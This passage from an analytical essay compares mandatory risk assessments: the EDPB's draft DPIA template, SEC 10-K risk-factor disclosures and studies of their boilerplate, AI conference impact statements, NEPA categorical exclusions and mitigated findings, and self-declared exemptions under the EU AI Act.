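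Other parts are easy to fill in with routine answers. The compliance section has 16 named rows, such as "Fairness principle" and "Right to rectification and to erasure". For each, the writer lists measures, discusses how effective they are and marks them as planned, partially implemented or implemented. A company could write most of these entries once and reuse them for years. Some of that reuse would be reasonable, because the company probably handles requests to correct data the same way in every project.

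According to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), controllers do not have to use the template and can keep their own methods of analysing risk. The consultation closed on 9 June 2026. Once the EDPB settles on a final text, national authorities are supposed to adopt the template as their only one or make their own forms compatible with it. The EDPB does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

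#### Arguments for a common form

The law firm Reed Smith expects a single form to raise the minimum quality of assessments and reduce work for organisations that operate in several countries, where each authority may prefer a different format. PPC Land reported that some privacy professionals welcomed the template for similar reasons, while others called it "mind boggling" that the EDPB had taken almost eight years.

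Shared headings, which American environmental reviews lack, would also make DPIAs easier to compare. A regulator could read what 50 retailers wrote about the same kind of chatbot, or use software to find identical answers about very different systems. A common form could lead to more repetition, but it could also make that repetition easier to detect if somebody collects the documents.

Lowering the cost of DPIAs would lead companies to write more of them for cases that do not need them. If a template halved the cost in the earlier example, the company would write a DPIA whenever it saw more than a 5% chance that the law required one, instead of 10%. Reviewers would then have more to read.

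#### Arguments against it

DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, warned in its response that the template could produce DPIAs that are "formally compliant but substantively hollow". It objected that the form does not distinguish compulsory fields from optional ones, so cautious companies will fill in everything. It also complained that the template duplicates records of suppliers, technical systems and cybersecurity risks that companies already keep under other laws. It argued that a separate section on data protection by design encourages writers to list safeguards in the abstract instead of connecting each one to a risk.

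That last criticism is convincing, and the EDPS similarly advised in 2024 that safeguards should match the risks identified. But DOT Europe's members would benefit from less paperwork, and some of its proposals would make DPIAs less informative. For example, it wants to remove the requirement to state what the assessment leaves out and why. Without that statement, a reader can't tell whether a company considered a feature and found it harmless or never thought about it.

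DOT Europe also argued that a simple staff directory should not need as much documentation as a large AI system that uses sensitive data. An ordinary staff directory probably would not meet the threshold for a DPIA. If companies are writing DPIAs for staff directories, better screening would save more time than a shorter form.

Another response, *The Illusion of Assurance*, criticises the template for relying on words where mathematics could give firm guarantees. One of its examples is differential privacy, a method of adding random noise to published results so that they reveal little about any individual. A number called *ε* sets the strength of the protection. Take any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data. For every set of possible results *S*, a differentially private method *M* satisfies

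Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

With *ε* = 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. With *ε* = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which is almost no protection. A company could describe either system as "differential privacy, implemented" in the template, because no field requires the value of *ε*.

A compulsory field for *ε*, the privacy-loss parameter in differential privacy, would be hard to fill with boilerplate, and an engineer could check the answer. It would be much more informative than the unexplained scores that the EDPS criticised. But differential privacy suits statistics about groups of people, and *ε* can't measure the chance that a camera discourages someone from joining a march. Many of the harms that institutions overlooked were of this kind, and they will still need careful description in words.

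In *Data protection impact assessment in the European Union*, Kloza, Calvi and colleagues (2020) had already tried to prevent form-filling. Their template requires a justification for every choice, including any decision that a criterion does not apply, and they recommend a written explanation if the controller decides that no DPIA is necessary. They also warn against using a template without critical reflection. Justifying every choice takes longer, and the justifications can themselves become boilerplate, but they let readers challenge the reasoning.

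### Common lists under the Digital Omnibus

Each national authority now publishes its own list of processing that requires a DPIA and may publish a list of processing that does not. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify several EU data laws, would amend Article 35 to create common EU-wide lists. According to the law firm Matheson, the EDPB would also create a common template and methodology, which the Commission would review and adopt through a binding implementing act. The voluntary 2026 template could then become compulsory.

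Lexgo reported that the EDPB and the EDPS welcomed common rules but want the EDPB, not the Commission, to control them. DOT Europe supports the lists and a common template but wants the template to remain optional.

An EU-wide list of exempt processing would work much like NEPA's categorical exclusions. It would also reduce defensive DPIAs, because a company that finds its processing on the list would no longer have to guess whether the law requires one. The effect on the capture rate depends on what goes on this list and on the list of processing that requires a DPIA. If the authorities combined all their national lists of processing that requires a DPIA, companies in countries with short lists would have to write more DPIAs. A broad list of exemptions would reduce the number required.

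The amendment is not yet law. Member states agreed their position on the Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data, The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A narrower definition would take some processing out of the GDPR, so Article 35's thresholds for DPIAs would not apply to it.

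The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, where the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy (*Ranking*, 2026). Until the two agree, the national lists remain in force.

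## Risk statements required of everyone: company filings and AI research papers

Environmental impact statements and DPIAs follow a screening that exempts some cases. Other rules have no screening and require a risk statement from everyone in a group, including harmless cases. Two such requirements have produced large public records: the "risk factors" section in American companies' annual reports, and the societal impact statements that AI conferences have required with research papers.

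### The risk factors section

Companies listed in the US file an annual report, the 10-K, with the federal markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since December 2005, the report has had to include a section on the risks that could hurt the company and its investors, though smaller companies can leave it out.

Many companies had published such warnings before 2005. A 1995 law protects a company from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany them. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) explains that courts refused this protection to companies whose warnings stayed the same while their risks changed. Companies that feared lawsuits therefore had good reason to list their risks and keep the list current, while companies with little to fear could omit the warnings. The 2005 rule required warnings from those companies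 too, so researchers can compare the text before and after.

The SEC told companies not to list risks that could apply to anyone, and it sometimes objects when they do. The building-materials supplier Eagle Materials once wrote that economic conditions might affect the value of its pension assets. An SEC reviewer called this "too broad and generic" (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016, *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*). Investors object too, as in 2015, when shareholders sued the furniture seller Wayfair because its section on competition did not name its rival Overstock.

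### Measuring boilerplate with software

Software can't easily judge whether a paragraph is informative, so researchers count features that tend to go with informative or uninformative text. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) did this for 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 companies filed for 1996 to 2013, using a statistical model to sort paragraphs into topics by vocabulary. The table compares the paper's median figures for risk-factor paragraphs and for ordinary business topics, such as products, customers and loans.

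| Measure | What the software counts | Risk factors | Ordinary topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Share of words in sentences containing a four-word phrase that at least 75% of companies used that year | 29% | 23% |
| Stickiness | Share of words in sentences containing an eight-word phrase from the company's previous report | 86% | 65% |
| Redundancy | Share of words in sentences that appear word for word elsewhere in the same report | 0.6% | 4.9% |
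| Specificity | Names, places, amounts, percentages, dates and times per 1,000 words | 14 | 54 |
| Hard information | Informative numbers per 1,000 words | 1.3 | 19 |

By these measures, risk-factor paragraphs are only slightly more boilerplate than ordinary ones, while statements about a company's internal financial controls are 87% boilerplate. Risk-factor paragraphs stand out because they are vague and change little from year to year.

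The 86% in the table overstates how much companies copy, because one standard phrase can make a whole sentence count as copied. Take an invented example: "The loss of key personnel could have a material adverse effect on our business." It contains no names or numbers, and the phrase "material adverse effect on" is so common that all 14 words would probably count as boilerplate. Now suppose the company instead writes "Losing Ana Ruiz before the Tucson plant opens in March 2027 could have a material adverse effect on our business." This sentence includes a person, a place and a date in 20 words, so its specificity is 150 per 1,000. But all 20 words would still count as boilerplate because of the standard ending. They would also count as sticky if last year's report used that ending anywhere, even though the warning is new.

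The specificity figure may understate how specific risk disclosures are, because risk paragraphs full of place names or patents may have been sorted under other topics, leaving the vaguest ones under "risk factors". Hope and colleagues avoided this problem by using the whole section as companies had labelled it. They counted about 54 specific words per 1,000, still fewer than in the rest of the companies' reports. They also asked accounting students to rate 95 of these sections for specificity. The students' ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's, so the measure partly matches human readers' judgement.

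### What happened when the duty widened

The median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013. Dyer and colleagues traced nearly all of the growth to asset valuation, internal controls and risk factors, three topics on which regulators had introduced new requirements. Text on risk factors added about 2,100 words, with a jump in 2005. They found no such growth in 16,038 annual reports by foreign companies that the SEC's rule didn't cover, which suggests that the rule caused the growth.

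They then ranked the American companies by how much their share prices moved from day to day. The riskiest fifth had already written a lot about their risks before 2005 and added relatively little afterwards, while the safest fifth added a lot. The safest companies' text was more repetitive and harder to read than that of the riskiest, with more boilerplate and fewer specifics.

This is unusually direct evidence that extending a duty to low-risk cases produces generic text. It doesn't show that the riskiest companies' text got worse as a result. A safe company may also have nothing specific to report, in which case generic text is accurate. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in such a broad study.

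The other two topics show that the result depends on the rule. Companies with weak and strong internal controls added almost identical amounts of text, as one would expect when a rule largely dictates the wording. But an accounting standard that required more detail on the valuation of assets applied to everyone and still left companies with little to report free to write little. Companies with many intangible assets, such as patents and goodwill, added more than twice as much text as companies with few.

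Nelson and Pritchard reached a more favourable conclusion about the 2005 rule. They compared companies at high and low risk of a shareholder lawsuit between 1996 and 2010. Before the rule, the high-risk companies wrote more, revised their text more each year and used plainer language. After it, the low-risk companies improved on all three measures and the gap narrowed.

Dyer and colleagues found that safe companies wrote worse risk sections than risky ones, while Nelson and Pritchard found that companies with little to fear from lawsuits wrote better ones than they had before. These findings can both be true if those companies had started with almost no useful disclosure. Nelson and Pritchard also tested how well the text predicted the later volatility of a company's shares. High-risk companies' text was the better predictor while disclosure was voluntary, but under the rule they found no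 significant difference between the groups. Low-risk companies' warnings may have become more informative, or high-risk companies' warnings less so.

### Whether investors learn anything

Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, concluded that the disclosures were specific to each company and useful to investors, even though nearly every large company had to make them. Critics had expected the new section to be useless. The researchers counted words connected with financial, legal, tax and other risks in annual reports from the first years of the rule. Riskier companies wrote more about risk, especially the kinds of risk they were most exposed to. Companies with a lot of debt, for example, wrote more about debt. Companies that wrote more about risk also had more volatile shares afterwards.

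Specific wording seems to help, but only slightly. Hope and colleagues examined 14,865 annual reports filed between 2006 and 2011. In the three days around filing, companies' share prices departed from their expected path, up or down, by an average of 4%. When a report's risk section was one standard deviation more specific, the departure was 0.08 percentage points larger, about a fiftieth of the average. Money amounts and dates accounted for most of this difference.

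To check that they weren't picking up a lasting trait of the companies, the researchers matched each company's 2006 specificity score with its share price reactions from 2001 to 2004, before the section was compulsory, and found no effect. They also looked at 627 sets of forecasts by Morgan Stanley analysts, who give each share a central price as well as an optimistic and a pessimistic one. A wide gap between the optimistic and pessimistic prices should mean that the central forecast is more likely to be far off. This held for companies with very specific risk sections but not for those with very vague ones.

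Companies may have good reasons to stay vague. Those that spent more on research were less specific, probably because competitors read annual reports. But in the controlled experiments in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, specific wording made people more willing to invest when the text focused on the causes of a risk.

*Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) provides the strongest evidence of decline. It compares 2006 to 2008 with 2009 to 2014. In the earlier period, the share, option and bond markets all reacted to unexpected risk disclosures. In the later period, the reactions were significantly weaker, and the disclosures were also worse indicators of which companies were heading for bankruptcy.

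Beatty and colleagues found that the decline came from newly added warnings losing their effect, not from repeated ones. Companies may have been adding risks to satisfy the SEC or their lawyers, without having learned anything new about their business. The financial crisis may also have made the earlier years unusual, since investors pay more attention to warnings about debt when banks are about to fail. The requirement already covered nearly every company in 2006, so wider coverage can't explain the decline. Near-universal coverage could still have contributed slowly, if companies took several years to learn how little they could get away with.

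Repetition can even make a document more useful to someone who compares it with last year's. Economists at Harvard Business School and the University of Illinois at Chicago found that changes to the text of annual reports strongly predicted later changes in share prices, although investors barely reacted at the time, as ThinkAdvisor reported in *Why You Should Read Those Boring 10-K Filings* (2018). Most investors apparently did not look for the differences. Options traders may be more attentive. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* found that when companies changed more of the individual risk factors in their filings, a measure of uncertainty based on option prices was lower.

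Changes in a company's risks are easier to find in quarterly reports, because the company has to update its risk factors there only if they have changed materially. Many companies publish no update, so an update is informative. Investors evidently treat one as bad news, since *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found significantly lower share returns around the filing date for companies that published an update than for those that did not.

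### The 2020 changes and the spread of AI risks

The SEC revised the rule in 2020. Companies must now describe "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones, and put any that could apply to other companies at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. Companies can still include boilerplate, but readers can use the new heading to skip it, as long as companies are honest about what is generic. The studies of length and market reactions described above all use earlier reports, so they can't show whether the revision has worked.

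Mentions of AI have since spread quickly through these sections. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. Some may have had good reason to, since a company that uses no AI can still suffer an AI-assisted cyberattack, while others may have mentioned AI because other companies did.

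The researchers also read the AI passages from 50 companies and found that boilerplate was common, including at the largest technology firms. Meta, for example, warned that there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products or services", which almost any company using AI could say. None of the 50 mentioned dangerous AI capabilities or people losing their jobs to AI. These omissions don't necessarily breach the rule, which concerns risks to the company and its investors, not to the public.

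Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not measure boilerplate systematically, so their study can't show whether the warnings became more generic as they spread. Researchers could test this by applying the specificity measure to companies that mentioned AI early and to those that mentioned it later. If the later companies' warnings are vaguer, the early companies' filings over time would show whether their warnings had become vaguer too, or whether the later companies had only lowered the average specificity.

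### Impact statements in AI research

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, told all authors to include a section on the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. The section didn't count towards the page limit. The conference gave little guidance, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), but the guidance did cover theoretical papers whose authors foresaw no effect on society. The statements sampled in that study differed in how specific they were about consequences and how certain the authors sounded.

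*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) covered the accepted papers as a whole and found that the average statement had 169 words, close to the 191 in an example NeurIPS had provided. Excluding opt-outs, the average was 184, which implies that at least about 8% of papers opted out. Statements averaged 117 words in theory papers and 211 in papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model that could write convincing news articles. Authors with more to discuss generally wrote more, so the requirement did not produce uniform text. But length is weak evidence of thought, and nobody had to show that the statement had changed anything about the research.

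NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist in 2021. A checklist takes less time to fill in and reminds authors of questions they might have forgotten. But a tick shows only that the authors say they have discussed the harms, so a reader still has to find the discussion and judge it. The original requirement lasted only one year, which is too short to tell whether the statements would have become boilerplate.

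Another large conference, ICML, dealt with the problem by writing the boilerplate itself. Its 2024 template required an impact statement but offered a standard one for authors with nothing particular to discuss. The standard statement says that the paper aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences, none of which needs highlighting. The template warned that use of this text would be apparent if someone later flagged the paper for ethics review.

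This sentence is probably the right answer for a paper that proves a slightly better bound on how fast an algorithm converges, and it saves researchers from inventing a paragraph about society. It also makes the remaining statements more informative, because their authors chose to write something. The danger is that a paper on recognising faces in crowds will use the same sentence. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many papers use it, although a simple text search would be enough. Someone could then read those papers and check how many had something to disclose.

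Reviewers can also give an easy answer. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces the ICML 2026 review form, on which reviewers judge whether authors have adequately addressed the societal impact of their work. Reviewers who are satisfied can enter "yes", but those who are not have to suggest improvements. Under the form's instructions, reviewers should reward authors who are open about possible harm. This is sensible, because authors who expect criticism for admitting a danger have good reason to use the standard sentence instead.

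### Statements that nobody has to approve

Like the agencies that pad impact statements, companies have legal reasons to keep adding text. If a company deletes a warning and the event then happens, shareholders can point to the deletion in court. Dyer and colleagues observed that companies seldom remove text once they have added it. That habit doesn't depend on how many companies the duty covers, so the declining value of risk sections is not clear evidence against universal duties in particular.

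The readers also differ from those of a DPIA or an environmental impact statement. A company can stay in business without the SEC approving its risk factors, and the SEC can comment on a few reports without holding up the rest. Investors can ignore a dull report, compare it with last year's, or pay an analyst to do so. An official deciding whether to approve a dam can't do any of this. The official has to deal with every application, usually has no earlier edition to compare it with, and may hold up other projects by reading carefully. Extra documents could therefore do more damage in an approval system than they did in the stock market. But the official, unlike investors, can refuse an application until the vague parts are fixed.

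NeurIPS came closest to having such an official. In 2020, reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and flagged papers that were otherwise strong went to a group of ethics advisers. The advisers received 13 papers, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. The advisers had so few papers to consider because the reviewers had already sorted through thousands.

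## Exemptions, lighter reviews and redesign to stay below the threshold

Regulators usually keep a broad assessment duty affordable by requiring less than a full assessment in most cases. *Circumventing the National Environmental Policy Act* (Moriarty, 2004) cites a federal task force's estimates that a short environmental assessment typically cost $5,000 to $20,000, a long one $50,000 to $200,000, and an environmental impact statement $250,000 to $2 million. An impact statement could also take more than six years. Agencies and developers therefore have a strong reason to stay below the threshold, whether by making projects safer or only by shortening the paperwork.

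### Categorical exclusions

An agency that wants to exempt a class of actions has to show that they normally do no significant harm. Under the 2026 guidance from the Council on Environmental Quality, it puts its evidence in a written record, consults the Council for about 30 days and publishes a notice, but it does not have to invite public comments. The evidence is often a series of past environmental assessments that found no significant impact. The agency can also rely on published research, its own staff's experience or a similar exclusion at another agency. The text of the exclusion should state any limits, such as "less than one mile in length".

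Agencies can also adopt each other's exclusions. The Council's search tool lists more than 2,000 exclusions from over 80 agencies. The adopting agency has to consult the agency that wrote the exclusion and tell the public which exclusion it plans to use. It may keep using the exclusion after the original agency has dropped it, as long as the reasons for it still hold.

Staff still have to check each action for extraordinary circumstances, such as a rare bird's last nesting site in the path of a half-mile road. When Moriarty wrote, finding one was supposed to send the action back for a fuller review. Under the 2026 guidance, an agency can still use the exclusion if it decides that significant harm is unlikely or changes the action to avoid the harm, and it only has to explain this concisely. Agencies may set stricter rules for themselves.

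The safety of an exclusion depends heavily on this check. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of every 10,000 actions in a class would do significant harm, and that staff catch 400 of them. The other 100 would go ahead without an assessment.

Moriarty accused the Forest Service of abusing exclusions. In 1980 it exempted activities such as research, internal reorganisation and routine road maintenance. It soon added gathering firewood and placing beehives, and in 1985 "small harvest cuts". By 2003 it was exempting harvesting live trees on up to 70 acres, salvaging dead or dying trees on up to 250 acres, and timber sales of up to 1,000 acres meant to prevent fires. The Council had encouraged agencies in 1983 to define their exclusions more broadly.

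This history shows that the exemption grew, but it doesn't show whether the forests were harmed. Moriarty relied on the wording of the rules and on lawsuits, including two with opposite outcomes, and a 70-acre cut may well do no significant harm. He also argued that broad exclusions can reduce efficiency because they cover some doubtful cases. Staff then have to check each action more carefully, and opponents have more to challenge in court. Moriarty reported that some agencies avoided exclusions for this reason and wrote environmental assessments instead. He wanted to limit exclusions to easy cases, which would exempt fewer actions but protect the exempt ones from lawsuits.

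Agencies that review energy projects use exclusions for 91% of reviews, so they evidently don't avoid them now. That figure doesn't show whether they use them properly, and Zapatka and Landau want every agency to publish its exclusion decisions.

### Changing a project until it falls below the threshold

If an agency finds during an environmental assessment that a project would have significant effects, it can start an impact statement or agree on changes that bring the effects below the threshold. If it agrees on changes, it issues a "mitigated finding of no significant impact" and the review ends.

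The Council opposed this practice in 1981, arguing that the possibility of mitigation did not remove the need for a statement. The Council on Environmental Quality (2011) later accepted mitigated findings if the agency or developer commits to the changes. Its 2026 guidance also lets agencies use such findings as evidence for a new categorical exclusion. If a finding depended on a project avoiding a certain time of year, for example, the exclusion should contain the same restriction.

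Mitigated findings may give developers a reason to improve their projects. Rawlins's *Institutionalizing the Mitigated FONSI* (finding of no significant impact) recounts that two federal agencies made this argument when they approved a Texas pipeline in 2000. They wrote that developers who want to avoid the expense and delay of an impact statement may often volunteer more safeguards than an agency would or could require. These changes may also be firmer than those in an impact statement, because a mitigated finding makes no sense without them. *Let's Bring a Bit of Substance to NEPA* explains that agencies must examine ways to reduce harm but don't have to adopt them. An agency can therefore describe a good safeguard in its impact statement and then approve the project without it.

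Suppose a regulator gives each project a risk score and requires a full assessment if the score reaches a threshold. A developer's project scores 8. A full assessment would cost $2 million, and a redesign that cuts the score to 4 would cost $0.5 million. If the threshold is above 4 but no higher than 8, the redesign saves the developer $1.5 million.

| | Threshold of 9 | Threshold of 5 | Threshold of 1 |
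|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of keeping the original design | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost of redesigning | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Cheaper choice | Original design | Redesign | Original design |
| Score of the chosen design | 8 | 4 | 8 |

With a threshold of 5, the developer saves $1.5 million by redesigning, and the risk score halves. If the regulator lowers the threshold to 1 to be more cautious, the redesigned project needs an assessment too, so redesigning only adds $0.5 million to the developer's costs. When almost every project meets the threshold whatever its design, developers have no reason to redesign to avoid an assessment.

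The table leaves out any improvement that the assessment itself produces. If assessments persuaded half of such developers to adopt the redesign, their average score would be 6, which is still worse than 4. But a threshold of 1 also covers projects that scored 2 or 3 from the start, which would not be assessed under a threshold of 5. The lower threshold could be better overall if there are many such projects and assessments often improve them.

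The incentive to redesign also depends on the cost of the assessment. If the assessment cost only $0.3 million, the redesign would not save money at any threshold. A data protection impact assessment that costs a few thousand euros gives a company little reason to redesign a product, but the cost of complying with the AI Act's high-risk rules might be reason enough. The incentive ends once the score is below the threshold, because a developer that has cut its score from 8 to 4 saves nothing more by cutting it to 2.

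Developers might also adjust their plans before anyone calculates a score. *Mitigation & NEPA* says it is hard to assess how much the duty to consider mitigation affects what agencies adopt, partly because the duty arguably distorts applicants' incentives when they propose projects. An applicant could, for instance, first propose a worse plan than it wants, then present the plan it wanted all along as an improvement.

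### The Longhorn pipeline

Changing the estimate of a project's risk can be cheaper than changing the project. Rawlins believed this had happened with a crude oil pipeline that ran 458 miles across Texas. The pipeline was more than 50 years old and had a history of leaks. A company called Longhorn planned to use it for another 50 years to carry gasoline, diesel and jet fuel in the opposite direction, at higher pressure.

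Two federal agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Office of Pipeline Safety, settled on 40 measures to reduce the danger. The measures included tests, repairs, leak detection and a captive breeding programme for an endangered salamander. In November 2000 the agencies found that the pipeline would have no significant impact with them in place.

Rawlins objected that this skipped the comparison of alternatives, which federal rules called the heart of an impact statement. The environmental assessment defined the project's purpose as letting Longhorn compete "through the use of its existing pipeline", which almost no other solution could do. It rejected other routes without detailed analysis and discussed laying new pipe only briefly. The trial judge would have found it reasonable to require new pipe in populated areas and near drinking water. Longhorn and the government also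 negotiated 21 versions of the safety plan in private, so the public could not comment on what each side gave up.

The risk estimates were flexible too. The people drafting the assessment changed their model several times, and the estimated number of leaks fell. The method they considered most realistic used a curve through three points, only one of which came from real data. In an email, the government's contractor called it a "reasonable goal" to cut the environmentally sensitive stretches to about 20% of the line, and the final assessment put them at 16%. In the risk-score example, this would be like paying a consultant $100,000 to recalculate an 8 as a 4. The developer would save more than by redesigning, and the project would be just as dangerous.

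The agencies believed that their approach had produced more safety measures than an impact statement probably would have. Rawlins called that conjecture, but it is at least plausible, because the Office of Pipeline Safety had no power to dictate the route and could get some concessions only by bargaining. The courts let the finding stand. The trial judge wrote that people near the pipeline could "only hope and pray" that the measures would be enough, but the law gave the agencies wide discretion. The appeals court was less worried and thought that, after public hearings and 2,400 pages of analysis, an impact statement would waste time and resources.

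Longhorn is a single case that a critic chose, and Rawlins did not report how the pipeline performed afterwards. It is good evidence that a mitigated finding can hide a close and political judgement, but it can't show how often that happens. Rawlins believed that long assessments with mitigated findings had become the main way agencies complied with NEPA, and the figures she cited give this some support. Agencies prepared an average of 508 impact statements a year between 1990 and 1995, counting drafts and revisions, compared with an estimated 50,000 environmental assessments a year by 1993. But those figures do not separate mitigated findings from ordinary ones, and many of the projects may never have had significant effects to mitigate.

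A mitigated finding also relies on changes that nobody has made yet. The environmental law blog Legal Planet complained in *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) that developers don't always carry out the promised measures, and that agencies may not check whether the measures worked or publish the results. Culhane's audit of 29 projects found that agencies mostly kept such promises, but those projects had full impact statements. Rawlins added that an agency may lose the power to enforce a permit's conditions once it has issued the permit. The Council's 2011 guidance tried to fix these problems by asking for monitoring, reporting and measurable performance standards.

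### Splitting a project

The developer in the example might also be able to present its project as two smaller ones that score 4 each. Neither would need an assessment, but the total risk would still be 8. Forest Service managers could be tempted to do the same with the agency's exclusions. Logging 210 acres of live trees would exceed the 70-acre limit, but three separate sales of 70 acres would each fit within it.

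Rules can prevent this by making agencies review the pieces together. The Council's older definition of a categorical exclusion covered only actions with no significant effect "individually or cumulatively". Congress left those words out of the definition it wrote into NEPA in 2023. The Council's 2026 guidance lets an agency combine several exclusions to cover one project, such as one for a building and another for buying the land. The agency must then decide whether the project as a whole is likely to do significant harm, and record its decision in a single document. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it only works if the agency acknowledges that the pieces belong together.

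The European Commission expects companies to try something similar with AI. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), under the Commission's draft guidelines a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by dividing a system into modules. If one AI agent collects facts about job applicants, another summarises them and a third recommends whom to interview, the provider has to classify the three agents together. A part can stay outside the high-risk class only if it is genuinely separate, does purely procedural or preparatory work and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

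These rules show that regulators consider splitting a real danger, but not how common it is. Researchers could look for it by counting projects near a limit. If the Forest Service approved many sales of 65 to 70 acres and hardly any of 71 to 75, some managers were probably shrinking or dividing their sales. Maps and dates would help distinguish shrinking from dividing, because a divided sale should have a neighbour that went ahead at about the same time. If a manager had only made a sale smaller, the threshold would have worked as intended.

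### Programmatic and tiered reviews

A less adversarial way to save time is to study shared issues once. In a programmatic review, an agency examines a whole plan or group of projects, such as solar power stations across a desert. When a developer later proposes one of the power stations, the agency writes a shorter "tiered" review. In a 2022 case about the Tennessee Valley Authority, the rule quoted by the NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, required the tiered review only to summarise and refer to the broader one, and let it concentrate on issues specific to the new project.

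This could reduce boilerplate directly. The agency writes one description of desert tortoises instead of copying it into 20 documents, and readers of the other documents can go straight to whatever is unusual about each site. But the general review could become outdated, or later reviews could rely on it for an effect it never covered.

Tiering is still rare. Zapatka and Landau identified only 161 programmatic or tiered reviews among 1,326 environmental assessments and impact statements for decarbonization projects, or about 12%. They also compared how long the different kinds took:

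| Type of review | Median time from start to decision |
|---|---|
| Standard environmental assessment | 421 days |
| Tiered environmental assessment | 734 days |
| Tiered impact statement | 593 days |
| Programmatic impact statement | 914 days |
| Standard impact statement | 1,087 days |

A tiered impact statement took 494 fewer days than a standard one. A tiered environmental assessment took longer than a standard assessment, so it saves time only when it replaces an impact statement, and then it saves 353 days.

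These savings leave out the time spent on the programmatic review. Using the medians, two tiered impact statements would together save 988 days, slightly more than the 914 days the programmatic one took. An agency that expects many similar projects should therefore save a lot of time overall. But a developer who had to wait for both reviews would wait 1,507 days, over a year longer than for an ordinary impact statement. The approach works best if the agency starts the programmatic review before developers apply.

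The samples were small and the times overlapped considerably, so Zapatka and Landau treat the results as a rough guide. Agencies may also have used tiering for projects that were easier to begin with. Zapatka and Landau did not compare the quality of the reviews.

### Exempting yourself under the AI Act

Under NEPA, a public agency decides whether an exclusion applies, whereas under Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act, the company that provides the AI system decides. A system used for one of the purposes in Annex III, such as recruitment, is not classed as high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions and does not pose a significant risk of harm. The table, based on Freshfields' summary, shows how the Commission's draft guidelines interpret the conditions.

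| Condition | Could qualify | Would probably go too far |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Finding duplicate documents | Labelling documents as more or less useful |
| It improves work that a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in the finished work | Reaching a materially different result |
| It detects patterns in people's past decisions | Finding hiring decisions that depart from the usual pattern | Evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics |
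| It prepares for an assessment | Indexing and linking files | Recommending how to decide a case |

The conditions give companies a reason to redesign. A recruitment firm could remove the feature that ranks applicants and sell a tool that only organises CVs for recruiters to search. This would spare the firm the cost of the high-risk rules, and applicants would no longer depend on how the software ranked them. The firm would have reduced the risk to avoid the paperwork, like the developer who cuts a project's score to 4.

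Providers are not supposed to be able to avoid the high-risk rules by changing only how they describe a system. For example, a provider can't avoid them by banning recruitment use in its terms of service while its advertisements suggest that use. Having a person approve each decision isn't enough either, although human involvement can help to show that the software plays only a minor part. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) counted over 130 pages of examples in the draft and concluded that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly.

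The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026). If the final text is as strict as the draft, the exemption will remove fewer systems from the high-risk class than companies might hope. The appliedAI Institute estimated that a quarter of AI startups have a high-risk product, without accounting for the exemption in Article 6(3). With a strict final text, that figure would be less of an overestimate.

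Lawmakers have also narrowed the class itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, states that software does not perform a safety function if it is meant only to assist users, optimise performance or make a product more convenient. This should settle some of the cases that appliedAI could not classify in 2023. Unlike the exemption, the change requires no special declaration from the provider. But software can still count as a safety component if its failure would be dangerous. Freshfields gives the example of a system that makes a gas boiler more efficient but could cause a carbon monoxide leak if it failed.

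### Who checks a self-declared exemption

Nobody has to approve an Article 6(3) exemption before the system goes on sale. The 2026 amendment kept the provider's duty to register the system in the EU database because lawmakers considered registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. However, the amendment shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarize why the system is not high-risk or list the member states where it is available. They still have to describe the system's purpose and name the exemption condition they rely on.

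National authorities can ask for the provider's full written reasoning. If they conclude the system is high-risk after all, they can order the provider to comply, and a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules can face a fine. The Commission's AI Office instead oversees most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Bodies that enforce equality law and other fundamental rights can request documents through the market surveillance authority.

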